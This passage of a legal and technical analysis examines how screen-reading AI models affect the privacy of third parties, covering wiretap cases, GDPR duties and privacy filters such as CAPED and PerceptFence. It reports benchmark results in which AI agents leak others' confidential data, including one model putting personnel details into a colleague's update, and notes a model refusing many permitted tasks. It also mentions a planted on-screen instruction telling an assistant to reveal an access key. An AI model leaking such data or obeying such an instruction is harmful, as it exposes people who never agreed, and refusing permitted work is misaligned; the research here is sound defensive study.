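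An older case is closer to screen recording. Software called TrustedForm made a video of everything a man named Javier did on an insurance website, including his answers about his medical history. The appeals court, in a ruling reproduced by Privacy + Security Academy (2022), revived his claim under section 631 because the website asked for his agreement only after the recording. But Javier was the person using the screen, and he was sending his answers to the website while the software recorded them. In none of these rulings did a court decide whether software intercepts a message by reading it from the recipient's display.

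### Whether the provider is an outsider or Ana's tool

An assistant's provider can argue that its software is just a tool for reading the user's own correspondence, which isn't eavesdropping. California judges disagree about when this argument works. Some treat the company as an extension of its customer unless it actually uses the data for its own purposes, while others refuse to if it is merely capable of such use.

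Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in a 2025 case about an AI system that takes pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that another court in California chose the same test in November 2025, in a case about software that analyses customers' calls.

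Microsoft should do well under either test, because it cannot see Recall's snapshots. OpenAI is at greater risk, because Computer History processes captured text on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could cite its promise not to train on the events it turns into memories, but a court using the capability test might ask what OpenAI could do with the text despite that promise.

A provider could also claim to be a party to the communication. In 2024 an Illinois court accepted this defence from the companies behind a home security camera app, reasoning that communication with the app "necessarily requires" their participation, according to Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Federal Court Partially Dismisses Wiretapping BIPA Claims Involving Home Security Products* (2024). That reasoning applies to the questions Ana types to her assistant, but not to her sister's email, which was addressed only to Ana.

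### How much training matters

A provider that trains its AI on captured messages looks less like Ana's tool, which is why the allegations about training helped the Otter plaintiffs. Training may also help plaintiffs invoke the federal exception for crimes and torts, since the provider does it after the interception and for its own benefit. If the sister's email reached OpenAI's training data through one of Ana's chats, the sister would have a better argument than if the assistant had only answered Ana's question. She would still have to show that the assistant intercepted the email.

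The exemption for a provider's ordinary business could protect some companies from these suits. In January 2026, an Illinois judge dismissed a federal claim against RingCentral, whose phone service transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas report that the judge considered this analysis essential to what RingCentral sold as an "AI-powered business communications platform". Koh had asked whether scanning helped Google deliver email, whereas the Illinois judge accepted AI analysis as part of the service itself. Under the Illinois judge's approach, a company could broaden its exemption by making AI central to its product.

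But the exemption covers only providers of communication services. Google might invoke it for Gemini in Gmail because it also runs the email service. The maker of a separate assistant that reads Ana's screen would have a harder time invoking it because it does not deliver her email. Courts have not yet tested either argument on screen capture.

### Whether Ana's consent is enough

Under federal law, Ana's consent probably defeats her sister's claim unless the crime-or-tort exception applies. Ana's consent does not defeat the claim in California, because her sister must consent too. Koh's ruling suggests that the sister does not consent merely by emailing someone whose software processes messages. Knowing that a company can read the messages is not enough either, because consent depends on adequate notice of the interception itself.

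A notice in Ana's email signature might count as her sister's consent if it was specific and her sister saw it before sending the email. In a current suit over SoundHound's AI phone agent, a restaurant customer heard that her call would be recorded, but argues that she was not told another company would receive and use the conversation. Notices also make it harder for many people to sue together, as in the Gmail litigation, because some will have seen them and others will not.

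### What harm the sister must show

In 2013, Koh held that a violation of the wiretap laws was enough on its own for standing. The Supreme Court has since required a concrete harm even when a company has broken a statute, in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016). Such harm is easier to show when a company collects the private content of messages than when it collects technical data. In April 2026, a court in California dismissed a suit against USA Today's publisher over the collection of IP addresses, locations and similar information, according to Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026).

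The Otter plaintiffs passed this test by alleging that the company had recorded, transcribed and kept their private conversations. The RingCentral claimant also had standing, because secret listening resembles an intrusion that courts have long recognised as a wrong. Ana's sister could make a similar argument about her diagnosis. But she would need to know that Ana's assistant had captured the email, and *Thele* suggests that she should be able to say what the assistant did with it.

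She might manage this if Ana showed her the note in the assistant's memory. Otherwise she has much the same difficulty as a bystander who did not notice Meta's camera glasses. A court can order a company to disclose records, but usually only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. She could try a state court, where the rules on standing can be less strict, as Bleicher and Landis note. No court has ruled on what someone must show when the only evidence of capture is on another person's laptop.

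### Consent in America and control in Europe

An American court would ask who agreed to let the sister's email be intercepted, whereas the main question under the GDPR is who controls the processing. California law protects the sister better in one respect, because it requires everyone's consent even if Ana's purpose is private, while in Europe the household exemption probably protects Ana. A provider that is only a processor under the GDPR could also be an eavesdropper under California's capability test.

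The GDPR covers much more of what happens to the email than the wiretap laws do. It does not require that the email be in transit, so it can apply to text on a display and to a summary the assistant writes afterwards. If someone is a controller, the sister may be able to have that summary erased. The wiretap laws concern interception and the use of intercepted material, so a court that finds no interception has little reason to consider the summary.

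Ana's 40 clients would be better off in Europe, where the household exemption does not cover their records. They would probably have no claim under American wiretap laws, because Ana opened a spreadsheet and nobody intercepted a message.

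## Software that keeps other people's data out of the assistant's view

A lawsuit begins after an assistant has already taken in someone's words. Filtering software tries to prevent that, or at least to limit what happens afterwards. It can act at four points:

1. Before capture, a rule keeps a window out of the screenshot or text feed. Signal's screenshot block works this way.
2. Before upload, software on the device covers parts of the capture and sends only the rest to the provider's model.
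3. Before storage, software stops certain details from entering the assistant's memory. Recall's filter for card numbers acts here, because it examines a snapshot and then discards it.
4. Before the assistant speaks or acts, a check removes details from an answer or a draft email.

An early filter protects Ana's sister from more people. If the assistant never captures her email, neither the provider nor Ana's manager can learn about the diagnosis from it. But Ana may not have asked for anything yet, so an early filter has little information for deciding what to block. A check on a finished draft can consider what Ana asked for and who will receive the draft, though by then the provider's model has probably read the email.

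### CAPED: showing the model only what the task needs

CAPED acts before upload. Shen and colleagues designed it for assistants that operate a phone through screenshots. They assume that the phone is trustworthy, and that the remote model follows instructions but may keep whatever it receives. CAPED works in five steps:

1. A small language model on the user's side reads the request and lists the app, the subject and the type of subject that the task needs. "Send a message to Bob in WhatsApp" becomes WhatsApp, Bob, person. The software also replaces names in the request with placeholders.
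2. For each screenshot, the software identifies the app and applies a default. Messaging, contacts and health screens start with all text and pictures covered. Galleries, maps, files and financial screens start with only the pictures covered. Settings and tools start fully visible.
3. The software divides the screen into pieces of text, icons and images.
4. It uncovers the pieces that the task needs. Text qualifies if it names the subject or is close to it in meaning. For a picture, a vision model checks whether the subject appears in it.
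5. The software paints over everything else, puts placeholders in the remaining text and sends the result to the remote model.

If the assistant tries to tap a covered area, CAPED can ask the user whether to reveal it. This happened only three times in the recorded tests, and the software approved each request automatically, so the tests don't show how real users would answer.

Shen and colleagues measured privacy with 28 tasks, in which they planted private facts the assistant did not need. Nine tasks used mock apps, ten used ordinary phone apps for files, photos and text messages, and nine used Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. The text-message tasks come closest to Ana's situation. While the assistant dealt with one contact, the screen also showed previews of messages from others about cancer treatment, therapy and divorce.

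An AI judge examined the screenshots sent to the remote model and marked the planted facts it could infer from them. A health, financial or legal fact counted three times as much as a contact's name. The leakage score is the weight of the leaked facts divided by the weight of all the unneeded facts, so it ranges from 0 (nothing leaked) to 1 (everything leaked). The scores below cover only runs in which the assistant finished the task, because otherwise a filter that hid everything would get a perfect score.

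| Version | Tasks completed, of 28 | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24 | 0.766 |
| Placeholders for names and similar text only | 24 | 0.752 |
| CAPED without reading the request | 9 | 0.028 |
| CAPED without checking individual pieces | 21 | 0.124 |
| Full CAPED | 25 | 0.268 |

Full CAPED removed about two-thirds of the leakage without reducing the number of completed tasks. Replacing names alone barely reduced leakage, since a message about chemotherapy still reveals an illness. The version that did not read the request leaked least, but mostly because it hid things the assistant needed.

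The results were weaker in Gmail, Drive and Photos, where leakage fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. This test covered nine tasks, too few for a firm conclusion, but it involved apps that people actually use. CAPED also struggled with open-ended requests, such as checking the latest item in an app. Leakage was 0.614 when the request needed broad access and 0.191 when it did not. If Ana asks her assistant to catch her up on her messages, that request needs broad access too.

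Shen and colleagues then ran CAPED on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 everyday phone tasks without planted secrets. The assistant completed 77 tasks without CAPED and 64 with it. With CAPED, it failed 19 tasks that it had completed without it, and completed six that it had failed. The researchers inspected the 19 failures and attributed seven to CAPED, six to faults in the test environment or the apps, and six to problems that the assistant could overcome in further runs. A stronger assistant might cope better with altered screenshots than the small open model they used.

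CAPED also added about 2.3 seconds to each step and nearly six seconds at the start of a task, although the researchers ran it on a computer, not a phone. Delays and failed tasks matter to third parties too, because the filter protects them only while the user leaves it on.

If CAPED does not recognise an app, it leaves the whole screen visible. Shen and colleagues chose this default to keep the assistant useful, and report that it hardly affected the results of the privacy tests. But in the AndroidWorld run, about 45% of the steps took place on screens that CAPED did not recognise. A friend who writes to Ana through an obscure messaging app might get no protection.

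### PerceptFence: looking for secrets on a shared screen

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) proposes a filter for assistants that watch a shared screen, for instance while an engineer debugs a program. The filter controls what the assistant may observe, retain and say. If the screen shows a support ticket, a secret access key and a malicious instruction telling the assistant to reveal the key, the software lets the ticket number through and replaces the key and the instruction with labels. It also does not store the key, and it blocks any answer that contains it.

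This describes the planned system. The released software does not capture a live screen, and its memory lasts only one turn of a conversation. The main results concern one component, a set of rules that replaces sensitive text before a model processes it.

Negi and Beshane first tested these rules on 9,600 pieces of text containing disguised secrets, such as passwords spelled with lookalike letters or card numbers with spaces between the digits. They compared the rules with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, on a quarter of the cases. PerceptFence neutralised 39.8% of the secrets and Presidio 26.0%. For identity and card numbers with separated digits, the figures were 82.8% and 18.3%, but Presidio does not try to reassemble such numbers. Presidio did better on the disguises for which PerceptFence had no rule.

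These figures have little bearing on Ana's screen, because her friends do not disguise what they write. In a more relevant test, Negi and Beshane created 480 images of screens that a support engineer might share, including a customer's record, a chat notification and a table of customers. After text recognition read the images, an extended set of rules neutralised 889 of 968 secrets and personal details (91.8%), compared with 58.1% for Presidio. PerceptFence neutralised 97.4% on three types of screen that the researchers had not used to write the rules.

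It also removed nearly a quarter of the useful words on those new screens. On one, it always deleted the address of the server the engineer was trying to reach.

The 91.8% figure covers only 968 of the 1,560 secrets the researchers planted on the screens. They left out the other 592 because text recognition garbled them, though a modern vision-language model might read many of those correctly. The same two researchers also wrote the rules, the screens and the scoring program, which they acknowledge makes the test less independent.

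The figures also don't show that the controls on memory and answers work. When Negi and Beshane ran the disguised secrets through the whole system, it protected exactly as many as the redaction rules did alone. They say they have not measured any benefit from the other two controls.

PerceptFence's weakest result for third parties is on names. It caught 49.2% of them, against 73.3% for Presidio, because its rules find a name beside a label such as "Customer" but often miss one in an ordinary sentence. That might be tolerable for Ana's spreadsheet if its columns have headings, but the names in her friends' gossip have no such labels. Negi and Beshane also point out that the user's choices in such a system are not consent from the other people on the screen.

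### What the assistant passes on

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) examined what assistants disclose from memory. In June and July 2026, the researchers used free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They revealed 83 types of personal detail about two invented people over a series of chats, then tested what each assistant remembered. Only Gemini would send emails by itself during the study, so the researchers also checked its emails for details that had not come from the current chat.

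Gemini disclosed 59 of the details (71%) at least once. The overall leakage rate, the share of attempts in which it disclosed the detail in question, was 31.9%. Jarin and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They planted the details in pasted text with cues such as "remember", then used prompts that could draw them out. The results show that memory can leak through email, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

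The paper calls this "3rd party" leakage, but its "3rd party" is the person who receives the email, not someone like Ana's sister. Some of the leaked facts did concern relatives, including family members' names, a mother's maiden name, and a user's estrangement from their family, and later disinheritance, after coming out as gay. Jarin and colleagues count these as facts about the user. They deliberately restricted the pasted text to the user's own information, so they did not test what happens when a user pastes in an email someone else wrote.

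Gemini disclosed only 10% of identifiers, such as passport and card numbers, but it revealed a miscarriage and heavy drinking. Like PerceptFence, it seems to have protected information with a recognisable format better than information that people would find painful to have revealed.

The "remember" cues also affected how much the assistants stored. Copilot retained 39.8% of the details from ordinary chats and 65.1% when the pasted text contained these cues. If Ana's sister writes "remember, this stays between us", she could make an assistant more likely to keep the email, though Jarin and colleagues tested pasted text, not text read from a screen.

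Ana may not find the resulting note. On average, asking the assistants directly revealed about 21 percentage points more of the details than their visible memory pages listed. Even after the researchers deleted everything they could and waited 48 hours, all five assistants still disclosed something. Average leakage was 17.8% for ChatGPT and 2.1% for Claude. ChatGPT's disclosures included a user's estrangement from their parents.

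### Testing whether assistants respect the setting

AgentCIBench, Goel and Gurevych's set of 117 requests, is the best recent test of contextual integrity for assistants that use a computer. It checks whether an agent includes something that was next to the right item, shares too much in response to a vague request, or sends information to the wrong person.

A low leakage rate can be misleading if an agent often refuses to help. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9% of them. When it attempted a task, it leaked 32.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely refused, so its rate stayed at about 14% after excluding refusals.

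Those results come from agents that received the apps' contents as structured text. Goel and Gurevych also had two Claude models operate the apps themselves. Opus leaked information in six of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or another result, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in eight of ten. In one run, Sonnet put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague. These samples are small, but they suggest that agents still leak information when they use real interfaces. There was no clear difference in further runs where agents worked from accessibility text without screenshots, so Computer History's move away from screenshots may do little to prevent such mistakes.

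The leading memory test from 2025 is CIMemories. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it gives an assistant more than 100 facts about an invented user and sets tasks such as applying for a loan. Labels mark each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. This is a good way to test whether an assistant uses the right memories, but *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) warns that many labels are missing from the released data. *Privacy in Action* (2025) made testing more realistic by turning written scenarios into exchanges between two working agents, one for the sender and one for the recipient.

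Some newer results are encouraging. *AskWearables* (2026) tested assistants with access to fitness tracker data, including in a scenario where the assistant drafts a message to the user's manager. Three leading models leaked data in at most one of 20 runs in any condition, even without a filter. AgentCIBench's deliberately difficult scenarios probably explain much of the difference between the two results. The best models may handle obvious cases well but still fail when the private detail looks relevant.

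Goel and Gurevych also compared ways to prevent leaks. In one, before writing anything, the agent had to name the recipient and state what would be appropriate to share. Averaged over three models, this cut leakage in attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised the share of tasks completed from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate filter that edited the finished drafts also reduced leakage, but completion fell to 22.5% because the filter had no information about the task and deleted details the recipient needed.

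Telling the assistant to think about the recipient is easy and seems to work. It could keep the diagnosis out of an email to Ana's manager, but the provider would still receive the diagnosis, because its model must read the information before deciding whether to share it.

### Sensitive data and whose data it is

Software can recognise a diagnosis without working out who is ill, and whose diagnosis it is matters for third parties' privacy. Ana may tell her assistant about her own migraines and let it mention them in a message to her manager, but her sister's illness is not hers to disclose.

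Most of the tests do not measure whether software can distinguish other people's information from the user's. PerceptFence's figures count secrets and personal details, whoever they belong to. CAPED's score counts planted facts that the task did not need. FORGETMENOT treats everything, including facts about relatives, as belonging to the user. AgentCIBench's scoring depends on whether a particular recipient should receive an item. This criterion sometimes protects other people, as with the three employees, but the scores do not separate their information from the user's.

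*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell whose data is at stake. Its 97 short scenarios, written with a model's help, cover things such as group photographs, shared calendars and group chats. In each, somebody is about to share information that also concerns other people. Eight open models answered questions about who was involved and whether the sharing was appropriate.

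Six of the eight models scored above 90% when asked whether the information belonged to several people, but the correct answer was always yes. Sharing was also always inappropriate, so a model that objected to everything would have got full marks for judgment. Naming the other people whose information was involved was a more informative test. Seven models scored below 74% on it, and the best scored about 80%.

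The two largest models in the Qwen family correctly rejected sharing the information in more than 90% of answers, but were much worse at naming the people this would affect. A filter would need to do both, since it cannot follow the sister's wishes without recognising that the information is hers. All eight models tested are older, and current models may do considerably better. Hussain and colleagues also tested only the models' answers, not their actions, so a model that passes their test might still leak the information when it writes an email.

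### One filter on Ana's screen

Suppose a version of CAPED runs on Ana's laptop while the group chat, her sister's email and the client spreadsheet are all visible. Ana asks the assistant to put Thursday's dinner in her calendar. The software covers the chat, then uncovers the messages about dinner. A friend's confession between those messages stays covered unless the software misclassifies it as part of the plan. The email also stays covered if the software treats email as messaging.

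The 40 clients are the least protected. CAPED leaves text visible on file and financial screens, and leaves everything visible in an app it does not recognise. Placeholders might hide the clients' names, but other details in their rows could still go to the provider, even though they are irrelevant to dinner.

Next, Ana asks for help replying to her sister, who has written: "The scan came back and it's what we were afraid of. Please don't tell Mum yet." The message contains no number or password and doesn't name the illness. But the assistant needs to understand it to suggest a kind reply.

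| What the filter goes by | When Ana asks about dinner | When Ana asks for help with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, using patterns such as card numbers | Sends the sister's email, because nothing matches | Sends it, for the same reason |
| Sensitivity, hiding anything about health | Hides the news, if it recognises it | Hides the news, so the reply may be useless |
| Task | Hides the email | Sends the email, including the news |
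| Person | Hides the email unless the sister has agreed | Follows the sister's wishes, if the software has any record of them |

The task-based filter gives the most sensible results, but in the second case, even though it is working correctly, it sends the diagnosis to the provider because the task needs it. Replacing the sister's name would protect her only a little, since the provider knows whose account it is and Ana has said the email is from her sister. CAPED does not control what the provider does with such information, and Shen and colleagues describe third-party privacy as partly a social problem.

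Later filters could still limit the damage. One could let the assistant use the email for the reply without storing it, but when PerceptFence's current memory control blocks storage, it also withholds the text from the model for that turn, so Ana would get no help. PerceptFence also checks answers for preset words and patterns, but this would miss "what we were afraid of". The instruction to consider the recipient looks more promising, because a capable model can infer that the sister's news does not belong in an email to Ana's manager or to their mother.

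A task-based filter also cannot work while software captures the screen continuously, because Ana has not yet made a request to compare the email with. The software could cover every private screen by default, as CAPED does before it considers the request, but a memory feature would then save very little of what Ana wanted it to remember. The software could instead keep everything on the laptop, as Recall does, and filter only what it sends to the provider when she asks a question.

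## What duties assistants should carry, and who should carry them

Even a filter that works as intended sends the diagnosis to the provider when Ana asks for help replying to her sister. Rules then have to determine whether the provider may keep the email, train on it or let the assistant mention it to someone else. European law already contains some of these rules, but others would need new legislation or a binding promise from the provider.

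### What the GDPR requires of a provider

Even if the household exemption protects Ana, the company behind her assistant needs a legal basis for processing her sister's data if it processes captured text on its servers and counts as a controller. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021) let a provider rely on its contract with a registered user to carry out that user's requests. But a contract can only justify processing the data of someone who is a party to it. Ana's sister has no contract with the company, so in practice the company has to rely on legitimate interest.

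The balancing test then depends on what the provider does. If the software reads the group chat to find out when dinner is, answers Ana and discards the text, her friends lose little privacy. A permanent archive of the chat is harder to justify because it is kept for questions that Ana may never ask. Training a model on the chat is harder still to justify because it doesn't help answer her question. Under Article 21, anyone affected can object, and the provider must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

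Health data has stronger protection. Article 9 prohibits processing information about health, religion, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but Ana's sister has not given it, and legitimate interest does not qualify. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A screenshot of Ana's inbox fits this description well. Read literally, the ruling leaves a controller almost no lawful way to offer continuous capture in the cloud, so providers have a strong reason to argue that they are only processors.

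EU legislators may relax these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, it would clarify how legitimate interest applies to developing and operating AI, and add a narrow exception for leftover sensitive data. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations must wait until the Parliament agrees on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

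According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the EDPB sees no need for a special provision on legitimate interest, because AI companies can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, warns that the Council's text would presume that AI companies' interests prevail, even over those of people who have never been their customers. The text mentions the right to object, but noyb points out that people would have that right anyway. If noyb's reading is correct, Ana's sister would have to object to processing she does not know about.

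The exception for sensitive data looks more reasonable. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* welcomes it, with conditions, for "incidental and residual" processing. It might cover a diagnosis that appears in the corner of a screenshot while Ana books a restaurant. It would be a poor fit for a memory feature that saves the diagnosis so Ana can find it later.

Two other duties apply before the software captures anything. Article 25 requires a controller's default settings to collect no more data, and keep it no longer, than each purpose needs. An assistant that records every app until the user excludes some is hard to reconcile with this. Article 35 requires a controller to assess the impact of any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The EDPB thinks voice assistants very likely need such an assessment, and software that reads every message on a screen surely does too. The article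 also requires the controller to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". A provider could cheaply give third parties a say before launch by asking several hundred people who don't use its product.

### Telling third parties

Article 14 applies when a controller obtains someone's data from a source other than that person. The controller must tell her, normally within a month, who it is, what it is doing with her data and what rights she has. It must do so sooner if it discloses the data to someone else or uses it to contact her.

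An Advocate General of the CJEU explained in a case about COVID-19 certificates that this duty matters because information enables people to exercise their other rights under the GDPR. For example, Ana's sister cannot ask anyone to delete a note if she does not know it exists.

But to notify all 47 people, the provider would have to collect more data about them to identify them and find their contact details. If most people used assistants, everyone would also receive so many notices that they would stop reading them. Article 14 makes an exception when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 62 UK GDPR* reproduces the recital on this exception, whose relevant factors include the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. A provider with millions of users could probably rely on the exception. It would still have to protect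 people in other ways, such as by publishing the information, but few people would look for a web page about an assistant they do not use.

A sign in the messaging app would work better. The operating system could notify the app that an assistant can read its window, and the app could show this to everyone in the chat, so the friends would know before they wrote anything. But the sign would also reveal that Ana uses an assistant, which might disclose her disability if she used it because she was blind. In a group, the sign could show, without naming anyone, that at least one member uses an assistant. In a chat between two people, the other person would know who that was, so Ana should be able to turn the sign off. Her sister's app should then show the presence of an assistant as unknown.

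Email has no equivalent channel, so Ana's sister would depend on a line in Ana's signature. Ana's employer can inform the 40 clients through the privacy notice it should already give them.

### Obtaining consent

The GDPR allows personal data to be processed without consent when another legal basis applies. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before software reads information stored on a device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. But the directive covers access to the device, so it requires Ana's consent but not that of the people who write to her. California's all-party rule comes closer to protecting her sister. OpenAI also instructs users of Computer History to get other people's consent.

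Ana's sister knows better than anyone how private her email is, which is a good reason to ask her. But a general consent duty would give each of the 47 people a veto over how Ana reads her own correspondence. The GDPR also requires consent to be as easy to withdraw as to give, so any of them could withdraw it later. Most users would probably ignore such a duty, as many seem to ignore OpenAI's instruction.

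Consent makes more sense for uses that go beyond helping Ana read and remember. She can ask a friend for permission to record a call, and he can give a meaningful answer. Likewise, a provider that wants to train on her sister's email should have to ask the sister.

### Capturing only what the task needs

The GDPR requires controllers to collect no more data than they need for their purpose. This duty would probably help the 47 people more than any other duty, because it protects them even if they never learn about the assistant. The rule is easier to apply to a single request than to a memory feature, which captures the screen before Ana has asked for anything. Current filters also make mistakes.

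Filtering also creates a legal problem, because a filter has to process a message to find out that it should not process it. The same problem arose earlier with voice assistants. They detect a wake word, such as the assistant's name, by comparing sounds on the device. Detection is probabilistic, and providers often set a low threshold so that the assistant rarely misses the word. A second, stricter check then runs on the company's servers. By the time this check detects an accidental activation, the provider may already have received a visitor's voice. The EDPB considers it highly unlikely that an accidental activation could count as valid consent. A provider that discovers one must have another legal basis or delete the recording.

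Andrew Cormack argues in Jisc's *Srry, you woke me…* that treating the wake word as consent discourages providers from fixing false activations, because even detecting one would be unlawful processing. The provider could only delete the recording, probably without telling anyone, instead of using it to make the software more accurate. Cormack would rely on legitimate interest and end the processing as soon as possible. The device would also alert the speaker and ask to use a five-second recording to work out what went wrong. It would delete the recording unless the speaker clearly said yes.

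The legal basis he suggests would suit a screen filter that reads a message only long enough to decide whether to cover it. But unlike a visitor, who can answer the device, Ana's sister is not there to answer a question from Ana's laptop. Legitimate interest also doesn't solve the problem with health data, because a filter that looks for diagnoses has to process them. The exception proposed in the Digital Omnibus might help. To keep her sister's words from reaching the provider, the safest design for now is to run the filter on Ana's laptop, discard the text it examines and test it with invented messages.

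### Keeping it briefly

The GDPR also forbids controllers from keeping personal data longer than they need. Some voice assistants stored recordings until their users deleted them, and the EDPB objected that letting users delete them does not replace a retention policy. The EDPB recommends deleting the data once the assistant has answered, unless the provider has a legal basis for keeping it. An assistant's memory files raise the same problem if they are kept until Ana deletes them, though the provider may not be legally responsible for files that stay on her laptop.

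Short retention limits what a thief or a suspicious partner can find, but it also makes the assistant less useful to Ana, who may need it most for facts she has forgotten. Different time limits for different kinds of data would help. Screenshots and raw text could expire within hours, and summaries could expire after a month unless Ana chose to keep them. A copy of a disappearing message should expire with the original, which would require the messaging app to pass the deadline to the operating system. Client records, and any notes the assistant has made from them, should follow the employer's retention schedule.

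### No training and no profiles

A ban on training with captured messages is perhaps the easiest of these duties to defend. Training is not necessary to answer Ana, and it is hard to undo. In the EDPB's view, a voice assistant's provider must stop training on someone's recordings if she withdraws her consent, but does not have to delete a model it has already trained. That rule would not fully protect Ana's sister, because models can sometimes reveal parts of their training data.

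Ana's training setting should not decide whether providers can train on what other people write to her. Providers could label text that comes from screen capture and exclude it from training, even when it later appears in one of Ana's chats. This would be much easier than working out who wrote each sentence. Providers can fairly argue that models trained on real conversations serve people better, especially people who write in dialects or unusual ways, but they can pay volunteers for conversations in which everyone has agreed to this use.

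A ban on profiles of other people needs more careful wording. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as health, behaviour or reliability. An assistant has to know who Ana's sister is to be much use to Ana, and an address book is not a profile in this sense. But a note that her sister is ill and has a hospital appointment on Friday is a small health record about her sister as well as a fact about Ana's week.

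The greater danger is that a provider could combine notes from different accounts. The assistants used by Ana, her mother and several colleagues may all hold notes about Ana's sister, and together those notes might reveal more than any one of these people knows. Users do not need their notes combined, so a ban would barely affect them. Within Ana's own account, the assistant should not infer sensitive facts about other people, such as an illness nobody has mentioned.

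Recognition features create another kind of profile. To recognise its owner's voice, a voice assistant may have to compare it with the voices of other people in the room, without their knowledge. The EDPB recommends running voice recognition only when the user starts it, and keeping the voice models on the device. The same limits would suit software that recognises faces in Ana's photographs.

### Not using what the assistant happened to see

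Privacy International imagines a user, Layla, whose assistant asks how she is feeling after last night's argument with a relative and offers to order her favourite food. She does not remember allowing the microphone to stay on all the time. The relative probably never agreed to be recorded and might be even angrier than she is.

Under the GDPR, a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. This gives third parties limited protection, because a provider could describe its purpose broadly as helping the user. A more specific duty would forbid the assistant from mentioning unprompted, or acting on, something it saw while doing another task.

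A complete ban would go too far. If a friend writes that she is thinking of suicide and Ana has not read the message, the assistant should alert Ana. Ana would also want a warning that a message is probably a scam. A better rule would let the assistant tell Ana privately about something sent to her, but require her request before it tells anyone else, fills in a form or buys something based on it. This would keep her sister's diagnosis out of an email to her manager about Friday. To keep reminders private, the assistant should also not show one about the scan while Ana is sharing her screen in a meeting.

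### Honouring apps' opt-outs

The GDPR doesn't expressly require an assistant to obey an app's screenshot block. But Article 21 lets people who use online services object "by automated means using technical specifications". Suppose a messaging app let Ana's sister attach a "no assistants" signal to her messages. She could argue that the signal was a legal objection, which a provider relying on legitimate interest had to respect. The signal would express her own wishes, whereas an app's developer may want to block assistants for commercial reasons.

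Operating systems are the best place to enforce such signals because they control what other software can capture. Their makers would also have to apply the same rule to their own assistants. Where competition rules would give rival assistants equal access, Privacy International would first ask whether any company should have that access. Third parties have good reason to ask the same question.

Some users need an assistant to read a blocked message. A blind user's software should be able to read it aloud, provided it does not store the text or use it for anything else. Ana's friends could then refuse to have their messages archived without preventing anyone from reading them.

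### Access and deletion

If a provider is a controller, third parties can request a copy of their data under Article 15 and its deletion under Article 17. The EDPB says voice assistants must offer these rights to people without accounts. If providers committed to honouring such requests, Ana's sister would at least have someone to contact.

But suppose she asks the provider to delete everything about her. The provider does not know who she is. She may appear in Ana's notes as "my sister", and thousands of people may share her name. To find her, the provider would have to search many users' memories and link the results to one person, which would create a profile of her that it should not have. It might also ask her for identification and so learn even more about her.

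Article 11 partly avoids this problem, because a controller that has no need to identify people does not have to collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify a person, her rights of access and deletion do not apply unless she supplies details that identify her. Ana's sister could give Ana's name and the date of the email. The provider might then find the note, but the note also contains information about Ana. Article 15 protects other people when a controller hands over a copy. Without this protection, a violent former partner could ask an AI company what a woman's assistant has recorded about him.

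For private messages, deletion requests should usually go through the user, in this case Ana. Her sister could ask her to forget the email, and Ana could use a command that removed the screenshots, summaries and cloud copies together. The provider would have to build the command and make sure it worked. Going through the user does not help someone who is afraid of them, so providers should also accept direct requests. They could delete data without confirming whether they had found any, although the person would then not know whether anything had been deleted.

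### Records held under professional secrecy

The 40 clients should be considered separately because Ana owes them duties whether or not she uses an assistant. If she is a doctor or a lawyer, professional secrecy already limits whom she may tell about them. That limit applies to her use of the assistant if letting its provider process their records counts as telling someone.

In Germany, doctors and lawyers can commit a crime by revealing a client's secrets. Since 2017, they have been allowed to use outside service providers when necessary, but they must bind those providers to secrecy. An ordinary consumer subscription is unlikely to meet that requirement. In 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. A general clause in the lawyer's standard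 contract would not be enough.

Professional secrecy also creates an exception to Article 14. If a patient tells a doctor that his mother has dementia, the doctor can record this without notifying her. The exception protects the patient's confidence, but it does not permit the doctor to show the record to an AI company. An assistant's provider should not be able to cite the doctor's duty of secrecy to avoid disclosing its own uses of the data.

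Professional secrecy protects employees less than it protects patients, since a manager who reads a sick note is not the employee's doctor. Employees' consent is also a weak safeguard because they may be afraid to refuse. The employer should decide whether an assistant may read personnel files, because if each manager decided, employees' privacy would depend on whose screen their records appeared on. The employer should also assess the risks and sign a suitable contract with the provider. Until it has done all this, the assistant should be off for these files.

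### The assistant as an aid to memory

There is a serious case against imposing many of these duties. People have always been free to keep letters, reread them and discuss them with a friend. Executives have secretaries open their post, and blind people have long asked others to read letters to them. None of these people had to notify the sender. If Ana can write about her sister's illness in a diary, it may seem strange to regulate her because software writes the entry.

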